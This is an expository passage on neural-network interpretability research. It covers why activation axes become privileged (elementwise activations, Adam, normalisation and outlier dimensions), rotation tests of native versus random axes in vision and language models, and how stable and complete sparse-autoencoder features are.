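In all these experiments, something treats the neuron axes differently from other directions. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested what happens when nothing in the activation function does. He trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then reconstruct it, on a standard collection of small photographs. Half used the ordinary tanh function, which squashes each coordinate separately into the range from −1 to 1. The other half used a version that squashes the length of the whole vector and leaves its direction alone:

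f(x) = tanh(‖x‖) · x/‖x‖

The two functions agree along the axes. For example, both turn (1, 0) into (0.76, 0). They differ off the axes, where the ordinary function turns (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76) and the second turns it into (0.63, 0.63). Only the second commutes with every rotation, so it gives no axis a special role.

With ordinary tanh, the activation vectors gathered during training into narrow beams, either along the axes or diagonally between them. With the rotation-friendly version, they mostly stayed spread out. For each plane through two axes, Bird counted the vectors that fell close to it, then added up the counts. The total rose from about 2,000 to about 200,000 as the ordinary networks trained, and stayed near 2,000 in the others. He measured a layer that comes before any activation function, so the function could not have arranged the vectors this way directly. Training must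 have moved them there because of what the later layers do. A similar contrast appeared with Leaky ReLU, a variant of ReLU that shrinks negative numbers instead of setting them to zero.

An earlier paper, *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025), used activation functions whose special directions can be rotated to any angle, and the representations rotated with them. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that elementwise activation functions cause alignment. But the layers Bird measured had at most a few dozen units, and the diagonal beams would make individual neurons harder to interpret. Some deeper networks with the rotation-friendly function also formed clusters in directions unrelated to the axes, which suggests that the data can produce distinct directions even when the activation function doesn't. *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*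 (2026) extends the idea and describes the units of a layer with a rotation-friendly function as "deindividuated", because no direction is special.

### The puzzle of outlier dimensions

Tim Dettmers drew attention to outlier dimensions in the residual stream of large transformers. It is surprising that a direction with large values coincides with a coordinate, though the large values alone would not be. If activation functions were the only cause of special axes, the residual stream would have none.

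In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a language model with 200 million parameters and a residual stream of 1,280 dimensions. They counted a value as an outlier if its magnitude exceeded 6. In a typical layer, between 20 and 60 coordinates produced at least one outlier on a test batch of about 131,000 tokens.

The threshold of 6 is arbitrary, so they also used kurtosis. The kurtosis of an activation vector's coordinates is the average fourth power of their distance from the mean, divided by the square of the average squared distance. If the axes are arbitrary, an activation vector is a weighted sum of random directions. The standard way to pick a random direction is to draw each coordinate independently from a bell curve and rescale the result to length 1, so the activation vector's coordinates should also follow a bell curve,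 which has a kurtosis of 3.

Kurtosis is very sensitive to outliers. If 1,279 coordinates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and the last one has the value 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads that 20 over all the coordinates, at roughly 0.6 each, and the kurtosis returns to about 3. Likewise, the real model's kurtosis was far above 3 on the stored axes and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation.

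### Ruling out the obvious causes

LayerNorm was the first suspected cause of the outliers. Before rescaling a vector, it subtracts the average of the coordinates, and it also multiplies each coordinate by its own learned number. Both operations depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that doesn't subtract the average and has one learned number for the whole vector. The new model performed just as well, and its outliers were, if anything, more extreme.

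Numerical precision was another possible explanation. Computers round the numbers they store, and rounding loses more information when large and small values are added together. A network might therefore benefit from keeping its large values in separate coordinates. With the new normalisation, the choice of axes should affect the model only through rounding, so Elhage and colleagues rotated all the matrices of a trained model. The loss changed by much less than it differs between models trained from different random starts.

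To test whether rounding could still matter during training, the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the "shared rotation" model, every layer applied the same rotation when it read from the residual stream and reversed it when it wrote back. All the layers therefore worked in one set of axes, while the stream carried information in another. In the "independent rotations" model, each read and each write had its own rotation, so no two layers worked in the same axes.

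Both models learned as well as the original, and in both the stream had a kurtosis of almost exactly 3. In the shared model, however, outliers about as extreme as the original's reappeared when Elhage and colleagues measured the vectors in the axes the layers worked in. In the independent model, only small traces of them remained, mostly in early layers.

The outliers thus follow the axes in which the layers store their weights, and they become large only when many layers share those axes. Since both models learned normally, the network can perform well without outliers on its coordinates. Elhage and colleagues suspected that Adam, the procedure that adjusted the weights, caused the outliers, but said they had not proved it.

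### How Adam can tell the axes apart

Training repeatedly computes the gradient, a list of numbers that gives the effect on the loss of a small change in each weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient (m) and one of its squared gradient (v), and changes the weight by

−η m / (√v + ε)

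where η is the learning rate and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients are usually small therefore moves about as far as one whose gradients are usually large.

Suppose there are two weights and the gradient is always (10, 0.1). SGD moves the first weight 100 times as far as the second. Adam moves both by the same amount, so its step runs diagonally between the axes. If the same weights are described using axes turned by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes about (7.1, −7.0), and Adam again moves equally far along both axes. In the original axes, that step runs almost entirely along the first axis. The slope is the same in both cases, so Adam's direction depends on the axes used to describe the weights. SGD would take the same step either way.

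This difference gives an argument that SGD should not produce special coordinates. If a transformer's architecture treats all directions in the stream alike and its random starting weights follow a bell curve, a rotated copy of those weights is exactly as likely as the original. SGD preserves the rotation at every step, so the original and the copy end as rotated versions of the same trained model. Every orientation of the final model is therefore equally likely, and the stored axes can stand out only by chance. The argument fails for Adam because squaring the entries of a gradient and then rotating it gives a different result from rotating it first.

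The argument shows only that Adam can treat the axes differently from other directions. It doesn't imply that Adam will put enormous values on a few coordinates. In the example above, Adam's step on the original axes pointed between them. Finding out what effect the different treatment has requires experiments.

### Adam against SGD

The direct test is to train the same model with Adam and with SGD. When a 12-million-parameter language model is trained on simple children's stories with Adam, its excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rises above 100. With SGD plus momentum, which averages recent gradients but does not rescale them for each weight separately, excess kurtosis stays near 0. SGD takes about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so such comparisons use small models.

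Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, repeated the comparison with models of 130 million parameters. They also tried a new method, OrthoAdam, which applies a fixed random rotation to the gradient, computes a step with Adam's formula, and rotates that step back. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Training method | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
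|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (rescales each weight, no momentum) | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

SGD with momentum reached a lower perplexity than Adam, though with eight times as much training, so the lack of outliers was not a sign of a worse model. OrthoAdam is the more informative test because it uses Adam's formula in different axes, while SGD also differs from Adam in speed and length of training. The outliers disappeared with OrthoAdam too. In a model with 1.4 billion parameters, OrthoAdam and a change to attention together reduced the average kurtosis from 352 to 3.0 on all tokens but the first, and perplexity stayed about the same.

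Adam's dependence on the choice of axes can change the function a model learns, as well as the coordinates the model uses to represent it. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, tested this with a symmetry inside attention heads. An attention head uses the product of two weight matrices to determine how much one token draws on another, and rotating both matrices together leaves that product unchanged. Singh trained pairs of transformers that initially computed exactly the same function but differed by such a rotation. Under Adam, the pairs diverged at the first step, about 10,000 times further than two models that differed by a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training, the products of their matrices differed by 56%. Under SGD, or a version of Adam with one shared scale for all weights, the pairs stayed together apart from rounding error.

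Adam seems to benefit from the stored axes in some way that doesn't depend on outliers. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains worse when the space of all the weights is randomly rotated at once, but that rotating each layer's weights separately does less harm. The smaller harm from separate rotations is compatible with the success of OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient of each weight matrix separately.

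### Adam is not the only cause

But Kaul and colleagues also found that OrthoAdam removed the outliers only when combined with two other changes, one of which was the normalisation with a single learned scale. When each coordinate had its own scale, as in most current models, kurtosis rose from 3 to 381. This fits the symmetry argument, because multiplying each coordinate by its own number makes the axes special whatever the optimiser does.

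The other change Kaul and colleagues made was to let an attention head's total weight fall below 1. An ordinary head must distribute a total weight of 1 over the tokens it can see, even if none of them is relevant, and heads often put most of it on the first token. In their main runs with 130 million parameters, OrthoAdam without this change reduced kurtosis from 142 to 20 on later tokens but only from 515 to 446 on the first. Based on these figures, the outliers and the attention to the first token seem to be linked at that token, although Kaul and colleagues describe them as unrelated phenomena. It isn't clear how they are linked, since the attention formula doesn't act on the stream's coordinates.

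He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, found that normalisation contributes to outliers even when it treats all axes alike. Like Elhage and colleagues, they saw outliers with every type of normalisation they tried. When they removed the normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable, the outliers became much smaller, even under Adam. At 7 billion parameters, kurtosis exceeded 600 with normalisation and stayed below 10 without it. They calculated kurtosis from each coordinate's typical size over many inputs, so these figures are not comparable with those above. Methods that apply Adam-like scaling in rotated axes also removed most of the outliers, even with normalisation still in place. He and colleagues conclude that extreme outliers come from an interaction between normalisation and Adam's per-axis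 scaling.

Their algebra suggests how that might work. The layers with the worst outliers were those in which the activation vectors for different inputs had become very similar. He and colleagues show that a measure of this similarity is the sum of a term proportional to kurtosis and a term that depends on correlations between coordinates. A rotation changes how the sum is split between the two terms but not the sum itself. Normalisation could therefore increase the sum without favouring any axis, and Adam could shift more of it into the kurtosis term. He and colleagues don't prove this, and there is still no full explanation of why Adam produces a few huge coordinates.

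### Training without outliers

Engineers want to remove outliers because they make models harder to compress. Storing each number in 8 bits saves memory but allows only 256 levels. Levels that cover −4 to 4 are about 0.03 apart, but if one coordinate reaches 20 and the levels have to cover −20 to 20, they are about 0.16 apart, and all the ordinary values become less precise. Large weights cause the same problem. When Kaul and colleagues stored the weights of their 1.4-billion-parameter models in 4 bits each, perplexity rose from 13.4 to about 3,578 for the standard model and from 13.3 to 13.6 for the model without outliers.

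The approach also works in longer training runs. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes Outlier-Safe Pre-Training, a recipe used to train a model with 1.4 billion parameters on a trillion tokens without producing extreme outliers. The recipe replaces Adam with Muon, an optimiser that treats a weight matrix as a whole and gives no axis a special role, as Singh proves for the symmetry in attention heads. Muon alone was not enough to prevent extreme outliers, so the recipe also uses normalisation with a single scale and adds a learned matrix after the table of starting vectors to spread large values over more coordinates.

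Changing the optimiser has much less effect once a model has already been trained. *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) compares models after further training with Adam or Muon. Muon gave lower kurtosis on four benchmarks, but the differences were small and there were exceptions.

### Large values without meaning

Kaul and colleagues propose that outlier dimensions, the coordinates with unusually large activations, are a by-product of the optimiser and correspond to no meaningful feature. Their reason is that the same coordinates are outliers whatever the text. For example, a coordinate that equals 50 for every token would give the activation vectors a very high kurtosis but carry no information about the text.

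A coordinate like that may still have a function. For example, a large constant value affects how normalisation rescales the other coordinates, and later layers could use it as an offset. Real outlier dimensions also vary at least slightly across tokens, and this variation could carry information. Kaul and colleagues did not test for this, and their proposal remains a hypothesis.

The rotation experiments show that a model doesn't need special coordinates to represent what it learns about grammar or geography, since models with a kurtosis of 3 predict text about as well as models with a kurtosis in the hundreds. High kurtosis is therefore good evidence that something in training treated the axes differently, but not that a person could interpret them. It also provides little information about the hundreds of coordinates that are not outliers. Comparing those coordinates with labelled text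 would show whether they track linguistic properties better than random directions do.

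## Comparing a network's own axes with random ones

A search over enough axes will turn up one that tracks sentiment to some extent, even if the axes are random. Finding that coordinate 7 tracks sentiment therefore means little until someone checks how well random axes do. The rotation test makes this comparison by scoring the native axes and randomly rotated ones in the same way.

The rotation loses no information, because a later layer could undo it and produce the same output, so any difference in score must come from the choice of axes. If the native axes reliably score higher, something about the network or its training has made them special in that respect.

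### An early disagreement

Two well-known experiments on image classifiers reached opposite conclusions. In the first, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues compared the images that most activated each unit with those that most activated random directions. In a network trained on handwritten digits, the top images for one unit were digits with a round stroke at the bottom, and the top images for one random direction were all 2s with a loop at the lower left. The top images for random directions in AlexNet, which classifies photographs, also seemed to belong together. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the space as a whole carries the meaning and that individual units are no better than random directions for studying it.

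They judged the images by eye, and top images can make an axis look more selective than it is. On the turned axes of the graph paper, the first coordinate was 4 for cats and 3 for cars, so its top images would all be cats even though it responds almost as strongly to cars. When images form clusters in activation space, almost any direction has one cluster at its far end, so its top images tend to look alike.

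In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) used a stricter measure. They collected images in which people had marked the regions showing particular objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeded at only 0.5% of image locations, and highlighted the regions above it. They compared those regions with the marked regions for each of 1,197 concepts. The score is the area of overlap divided by the total area that either covers, so false alarms and misses both lower it. If a unit highlights 100 pixels of lamps and 100 pixels of other things, and misses another 300 pixels of lamps, its score for lamps is 100/500, or 0.2.

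Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if its best score exceeded 0.04, and counted how many different concepts had a detector. They did this for a layer of 256 units in a version of AlexNet trained to recognise places. A random rotation reduced the count by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it by less. An extended version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports a significant drop in the count for both networks tested.

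A threshold of 0.04 is lenient, because highlighted and marked regions of the same size need to share only about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds did not change their qualitative results. They also checked the labels with human raters. Among the units in this layer that people found interpretable, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels as descriptions of the top image regions, compared with 91% of labels written by people.

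The two results are compatible. A random direction can have top images that look alike and still be a poor detector, because it misses many examples of the concept or responds to other things. The viewers in the earlier experiment could also choose any description that fitted the images, while Bau and colleagues fixed their concepts in advance. The measure Bau and colleagues used is better evidence about what a unit represents, so the native axes of this layer were probably not arbitrary. But the rotated axes still detected about a fifth as many concepts, so finding an interpretable direction is not in itself surprising.

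### Whether a readable unit is stable or important

Top-activating examples can also mislead researchers who study language models. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues fed sentences to BERT, a 2018 language model, and read the ones that most activated a chosen neuron in its final layer. In one dataset, the top sentences for neuron 221 included questions about the meaning of particular songs, but other datasets suggested different interpretations. According to a 2023 survey, *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers*, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

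One reason is that a dataset covers only part of activation space, so the sentences furthest along an axis may be questions about songs in one dataset and something unrelated in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish directions that track a concept locally, within one region of the space, from those that track it globally. The survey reports that BERT has meaningful global directions.

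Some neurons may be less prone to the illusion. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that neurons that promote one particular next token are more likely to keep the same role in different contexts. It also draws its examples from varied text, but acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron responds most strongly in only one kind of text. A rotation test on a single dataset has the same weakness, because the native axes might have an advantage only on that dataset.

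A unit can also be easy to read but contribute little to the output. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how strongly each unit in several image classifiers preferred one class:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activity for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average for all the others. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers then set each unit's output to zero and measured the change in the network's loss. In a small network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and the change in loss was 0.095. In a larger network trained on small photographs, it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

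Removing units one at a time can underestimate their importance, because other units may carry the same information. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that experiments removing many units together suggested that selectivity does help. Leavitt and Morcos avoided the problem by penalising selectivity during training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reports that their networks did not need class-selective units, and that learning them sometimes made performance worse.

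None of this is a rotation test. Morcos and colleagues removed individual units but not individual random directions. For random directions, they only added noise to all the units at once. Their results are a reason not to equate readability with importance, but they don't show whether native axes are more important than random ones. The results also cover only selectivity for whole classes, and a unit that detects fur or wheels may be useful even if it has low selectivity for any class.

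### Axes shared by separately trained networks

Researchers can run a rotation test without a list of concepts by comparing two networks. This tests whether a basis is privileged in the convergent sense. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, had already asked whether one network's units could be reordered to match a second network's units one to one.

Later findings seemed to conflict. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023), researchers rotated the layers of a trained image classifier one after another, retraining the layers above each time. Even with retraining, the error rose about as much as if the rotated layers had never been trained, so the native axes were important to the network. But except in the narrowest networks, the units of two trained networks matched each other less well than those of two untrained ones, which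 the researchers took as evidence that separately trained networks don't converge on the same axes.

Khosla and Williams reached the opposite conclusion in *Soft Matching Distance* (2023). They gradually rotated the axes of one image classifier and measured how well its units matched those of another. The native axes matched better than chance, even between networks with different designs or training data.

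The difference may come from the choice of baseline. Training can make two networks less alike overall while aligning what they still share more closely with their units. Comparing the trained networks with untrained ones measures the change in overall similarity, while comparing them with rotated copies of themselves measures the alignment with units. Rotated copies are the better control for a question about axes because they have the same geometry as the originals.

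Khosla and colleagues applied the same idea to networks for vision and hearing and to brain recordings. They found consistent axes across individuals, across networks with different designs and training objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. Their measure also separated good models of the brain from worse ones that scored about the same on standard measures, which ignore rotation. The networks had no built-in knowledge of what people care about, so the shared axes don't depend on it. They also found that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, which fits the energy argument of Whittington and colleagues.

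A related experiment tested whether the shared axes help a network do its task. Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers. Some had an extra objective that pulled one layer towards the axes of a reference network, and others had one that pushed it away. At every layer tested, the networks pulled towards the reference classified images more accurately. But the alignment measure depends on the information in the layer as well as on its axes. Pushing a network away from a successful reference could therefore remove useful information, which would lower accuracy even if the axes were unimportant.

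### Twelve language models

De Varda and colleagues applied the rotation test to language models in November 2026. They studied the residual stream of 12 models from six families, with between 124 million and 3 billion parameters. The architecture gives the stream's coordinates no special role, so this is a harder test than one on the neurons of an MLP layer would be. Nine of the models were transformers, and the other three were versions of Mamba, which doesn't use attention.

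The matching procedure starts with two models that have processed the same sentences. Each coordinate of the first model has one value per sentence, averaged over the sentence's tokens. For each coordinate of the second model, De Varda and colleagues find the coordinate of the first that correlates with it most strongly, positively or negatively. They choose these matches on 60% of the sentences and recalculate the correlations on a separate 20%. The score is the average of these recalculated correlations over all the coordinates of the second model. They then repeat the matching and scoring for ten random rotations of the first model's axes.

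The score for random axes also uses the best match, so it is well above zero. Suppose a target is an exact mixture of 768 uncorrelated coordinates with equal variance. A typical random axis would correlate with it at only about 0.04, but the best of 768 random axes would reach about 0.12. Real activation vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, which can raise the random score further. The useful measure is therefore the gap between the native and random scores.

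With 627 sentences on a broad range of topics, the average score was 0.27 on the native axes and 0.25 on random ones. The gap was 0.021 before rounding, and all 12 pairs of models scored higher on the native axes. Each pair included Pythia-160M, a small model with several copies trained from different random starts. Two of these copies matched each other best, at 0.30, but their gap was about the same as that of the other pairs. The models therefore seem to share a slight preference for certain axes even when their designs differ.

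De Varda and colleagues also matched the models' coordinates with the activity of small regions, or voxels, in the brain's language network, using scans from two earlier experiments in which people had read the same 627 sentences. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, drops of about 17% and 27%. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments. The correlations are low partly because brain scans are noisy. Even among the most reliable voxels, a voxel's responses to the same sentences in two sessions had an average correlation of only 0.089 in the first experiment and 0.131 in the second. When the researchers counted only positive correlations as matches, the result for the second experiment became marginal, which they attribute to an unusual feature of one model's late layers.

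Neither comparison shows that a person could say what a coordinate represents. De Varda and colleagues therefore also matched coordinates with five sets of linguistic features. Three sets contain pairs of correct and incorrect items, such as "Consider caterpillars, and other insects" and "Consider caterpillars, and other gems". The other two contain people's ratings of 13,372 words.

| Feature | Native score minus random score | Models with a positive gap | Score after the best rotation found |
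|---|---|---|---|
| Correct endings on made-up words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.68 |
| Grammatical sentences | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.78 |
| Correct categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.59 |
| Strength of sensory associations | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.60 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.60 |

These gaps are evidence of privilege in the content sense, though the features may not match their labels exactly. Ungrammatical sentences are usually also unexpected, so a coordinate that tracks surprise could appear to track grammar.

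The researchers compared pairs of Pythia models at 29 points in training, for five model sizes, to test whether the architecture alone produces the gap. Before training, the average gap was 0.003, too small to distinguish from zero. By the end it was 0.014, and it had grown at every size. In the four larger sizes, the match between the two models peaked early and then fell, while the gap continued to widen. This combination could explain the earlier disagreement about convergence in image classifiers.

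The preference for native axes is therefore mostly learned. The Adam optimizer is one possible cause. De Varda and colleagues suggest another, which could operate alongside Adam. If only a few MLP neurons write strongly to a coordinate, the coordinate may come to respond to the same things as those neurons. In a study comparing networks with brain scans, Robinson (2025) found that specialised units could emerge in layers with no nonlinearity on their output, depending on how the network was trained.

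### How a small effect can be consistent

A correlation of 0.27 accounts for about 7% of the variation in a coordinate, and one of 0.25 for about 6%, so knowing the native axes helps very little in predicting any one coordinate of another model. But each pair's score is an average over hundreds of coordinates, several layers and ten rotations, so most of the random variation cancels out and even a small difference becomes visible. Similarly, 100,000 tosses would leave no doubt that a coin landing heads 52% of the time is biased, even though knowing about the bias barely helps to predict a single toss.

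If each pair's gap were equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of all 12 having the same sign would be 2/4,096, or about 0.0005, which is the p-value de Varda and colleagues report. It would be the same if every gap were ten times smaller. The p-value probably overstates the certainty somewhat, because every pair includes the same Pythia model and several of the other models are different sizes of one design. The agreement with brain data and linguistic features makes a fluke less likely.

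Outlier dimensions could produce a gap like this on their own. Suppose one of 768 coordinates varies 20 times as much as each of the others. After a random rotation, about a third of the variation in every new axis comes from that one coordinate. This makes the random axes worse at matching anything else, even if none of the other native coordinates is special. De Varda and colleagues left out the first token of each sentence and some final tokens because their very large activation vectors had inflated the results. They also rescaled every coordinate to the same spread, which removes the problem for the remaining tokens as long as the rescaling comes before the rotation.

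### What "partially canonical" means

De Varda and colleagues call a basis canonical if its axes match the targets as well as any rotated axes could. To estimate that limit, they started from the native axes, adjusted the rotation step by step to raise the matching score, and measured the result on held-out data. The best rotation they found beat the native axes for all 12 models on every target. They call the native axes "partially canonical" because the native score lies between the random score and this limit.

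The native axes are usually much closer to random axes than to the best rotation. Their gap to the best rotation was smaller for the brain data than for other models or for linguistic features. When the researchers included every voxel in the language network, the average correlation in the first experiment was 0.037 for random axes, 0.044 for native axes and 0.057 for the best rotation. The native axes were about a third of the way from random to best, and the fraction was similar in the second experiment. In the vision and hearing networks that Khosla and colleagues studied, the native axes came much closer to the best rotation.

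The five linguistic feature sets contain only 23 separate targets, and even the smallest models have 768 coordinates, so a rotation can turn one axis towards each target without regard to where the other axes point. The high scores therefore show that some direction in the stream predicts grammaticality well, which a trained probe could also have shown. The small number of targets also makes it less surprising that one shared rotation worked about as well for all the features as a separate rotation for each. The result doesn't imply that the hundreds of other axes in the rotated basis would be readable.

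An average score also hides differences between coordinates. A gap of 0.021 could mean that every coordinate is slightly better aligned than a random axis, or that 5% of the coordinates are better by 0.42 and the rest are no better. In the first case, individual coordinates would be nearly useless to someone trying to interpret them, but in the second, a few dozen would be worth studying.

Some evidence suggests that useful information is concentrated in a small number of native coordinates. De Varda and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the linguistic features from all the coordinates together. In every model, the probes put more of their weight on a few coordinates when they used the native axes than when they used random ones. But the probes aren't part of the model, and its later layers may read the same information from a different direction or not use it at all. To find out,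 researchers would have to change one of these coordinates while the model runs and compare the effect with that of an equally large change along random directions.

Even the best rotation keeps its axes at right angles, so it cannot give each feature its own axis if the stream holds features in superposition. The directions that Klindt and colleagues found by clustering did not have to be at right angles. The advantage of these directions over neurons was largest for colour and smaller for whole categories of object.

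## Sparse autoencoders and other searches for better units

The dictionary of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can contain more directions than the layer has dimensions, and these directions can lie at any angle to one another, unlike rotated axes. This makes SAEs suited to finding features in superposition, and they have become the most widely used tool for doing so.

Researchers first hoped that neurons and attention heads would be the right units, but looked for others because so many neurons were polysemantic (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, 2025). Some hoped that SAEs would eventually list every feature in a model. People might then be able to use the list to check safety properties, such as that a model will never lie (Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). The list would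 need what Leask and colleagues call canonical units, which are unique, complete and atomic (nobody could split them into simpler ones). De Varda and colleagues used "canonical" in a less strict sense.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector h into a much longer list z, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

z = ReLU(W₁h + b₁)

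ĥ = W₂z + b₂

Each entry of z is a latent. The matching column of W₂ is that latent's direction in activation space, and together the columns form the dictionary. Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_F)

where F is the number of latents. The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises activity, so most latents are zero on most inputs, and α sets the balance between the two. The usual recipe fixes every dictionary direction at length 1, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the directions. Many recent SAEs have no penalty and instead keep only the k largest latents. These are TopK SAEs.

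Suppose a layer with two dimensions represents "blue" as 3 on the first axis and "square" as 4 on the second, so that a blue square is at (3, 4). A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rebuilds that vector exactly, with latents of 3 and 4. If α is 0.1, the loss is 0.7. Now add a third direction, (0.6, 0.8), and use this encoder:

z₁ = ReLU(h₁ − h₂)

z₂ = ReLU(h₂ − 4h₁/3)

z₃ = ReLU(5h₁/3 + 5h₂/4 − 5)

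For the blue square, z₁ and z₂ are now zero and z₃ is 5. The reconstruction, 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), is again exact, but the loss is only 0.5. Plain blue at (3, 0) and plain squares at (0, 4) still activate only their own latents. The loss is therefore lower with three latents, although the layer represents only two features.

### The first dictionaries

In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic trained SAEs on the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer. They found latents much easier to interpret than the neurons, including ones for Arabic script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, the base64 latent split into three, for letters, digits and encoded text. They conjectured that a large enough dictionary might contain the network's true features.

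In 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million latents. One latent responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. When the researchers held this latent at a high value, the model brought up the bridge in answers to unrelated questions. The larger dictionaries also had latents for particular chemical elements that a smaller one lacked.

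These results showed that SAEs find directions that people can interpret and that affect behaviour. But any direction that overlaps with the one the network uses for the bridge would also affect what it writes about bridges. Researchers have since tested more directly whether the latents are the units the network itself uses.

### Different starting points

If a network has a definite set of units and SAEs find them, two SAEs trained on the same activations should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose tested this on the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same text in the same order, so that only the random starting weights differed. They then paired the latents of the two SAEs one to one, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once using the encoder weights and once using the dictionary directions.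 A latent counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

Only 42% of latents were shared. The figure was 30% for SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a much larger model. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight. The standard for a match was fairly lenient, because a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of about 45 degrees, although two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions would almost never be that close.

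Many of the unshared latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore misses interpretable features that another would learn.

*Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) had earlier reported a more encouraging result, that training was robust to the choice of random seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies of GPT-2 used smaller dictionaries and the activity penalty. In their own experiments, they found more overlap across seeds with that penalty than with TopK.

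The best reply so far is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), who trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2's residual stream. About 52% of latents were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. The unstable latents were active less often and had less effect. Removing them did little harm to the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many of them as of the stable ones. Descriptions of the unstable latents also mentioned word fragments much more often than descriptions of the stable ones, which more often mentioned phrases and broader meanings.

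Together, the unstable latents covered much the same region of activation space in each run, and only their directions within it varied. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data that had 80 features pointing in general directions and 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but a latent for one of the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. There are many ways to cover a plane with 20 directions, and each run produced a different one.

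More training reduced the share of unstable latents to about 8% but no further. The activity penalty almost eliminated them but made the reconstruction worse. With about 62 latents active at a time, the penalized SAE explained 83% of the variance in the activations, while a TopK SAE with 64 active latents explained 89%.

So instability seems to be a smaller problem than the 30% figure suggests, at least in GPT-2. But reproducible latents may not be the network's own units, because all 96 SAEs minimised the same loss. In the example above, that loss could lead every run to learn a "blue square" latent.

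### Different dictionary sizes

Leask and colleagues tested whether SAEs are complete by adding latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. They used eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents each. Adding a latent whose direction was unlike any in the smaller SAE usually improved the reconstruction, so the smaller SAE had missed something. Adding a latent similar to an existing one usually made the reconstruction worse, because the same information was then included twice. Replacing the existing latent with the similar ones from the larger SAE avoided this problem.

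Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as "blue square" resembles both "blue" and "square". With three colours and three shapes, six latents are enough to describe every combination, but nine latents, one for each combination, allow only one to be active at a time instead of two. Enlarging an SAE can therefore move its latents away from the simplest features.

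In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a second SAE on the 49,152 dictionary directions of a GPT-2 SAE. This "meta-SAE" broke a latent for Einstein into parts including "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Like the first SAE, however, the meta-SAE favours sparse sums, so this result does not prove that GPT-2 builds its representation of Einstein from those parts.

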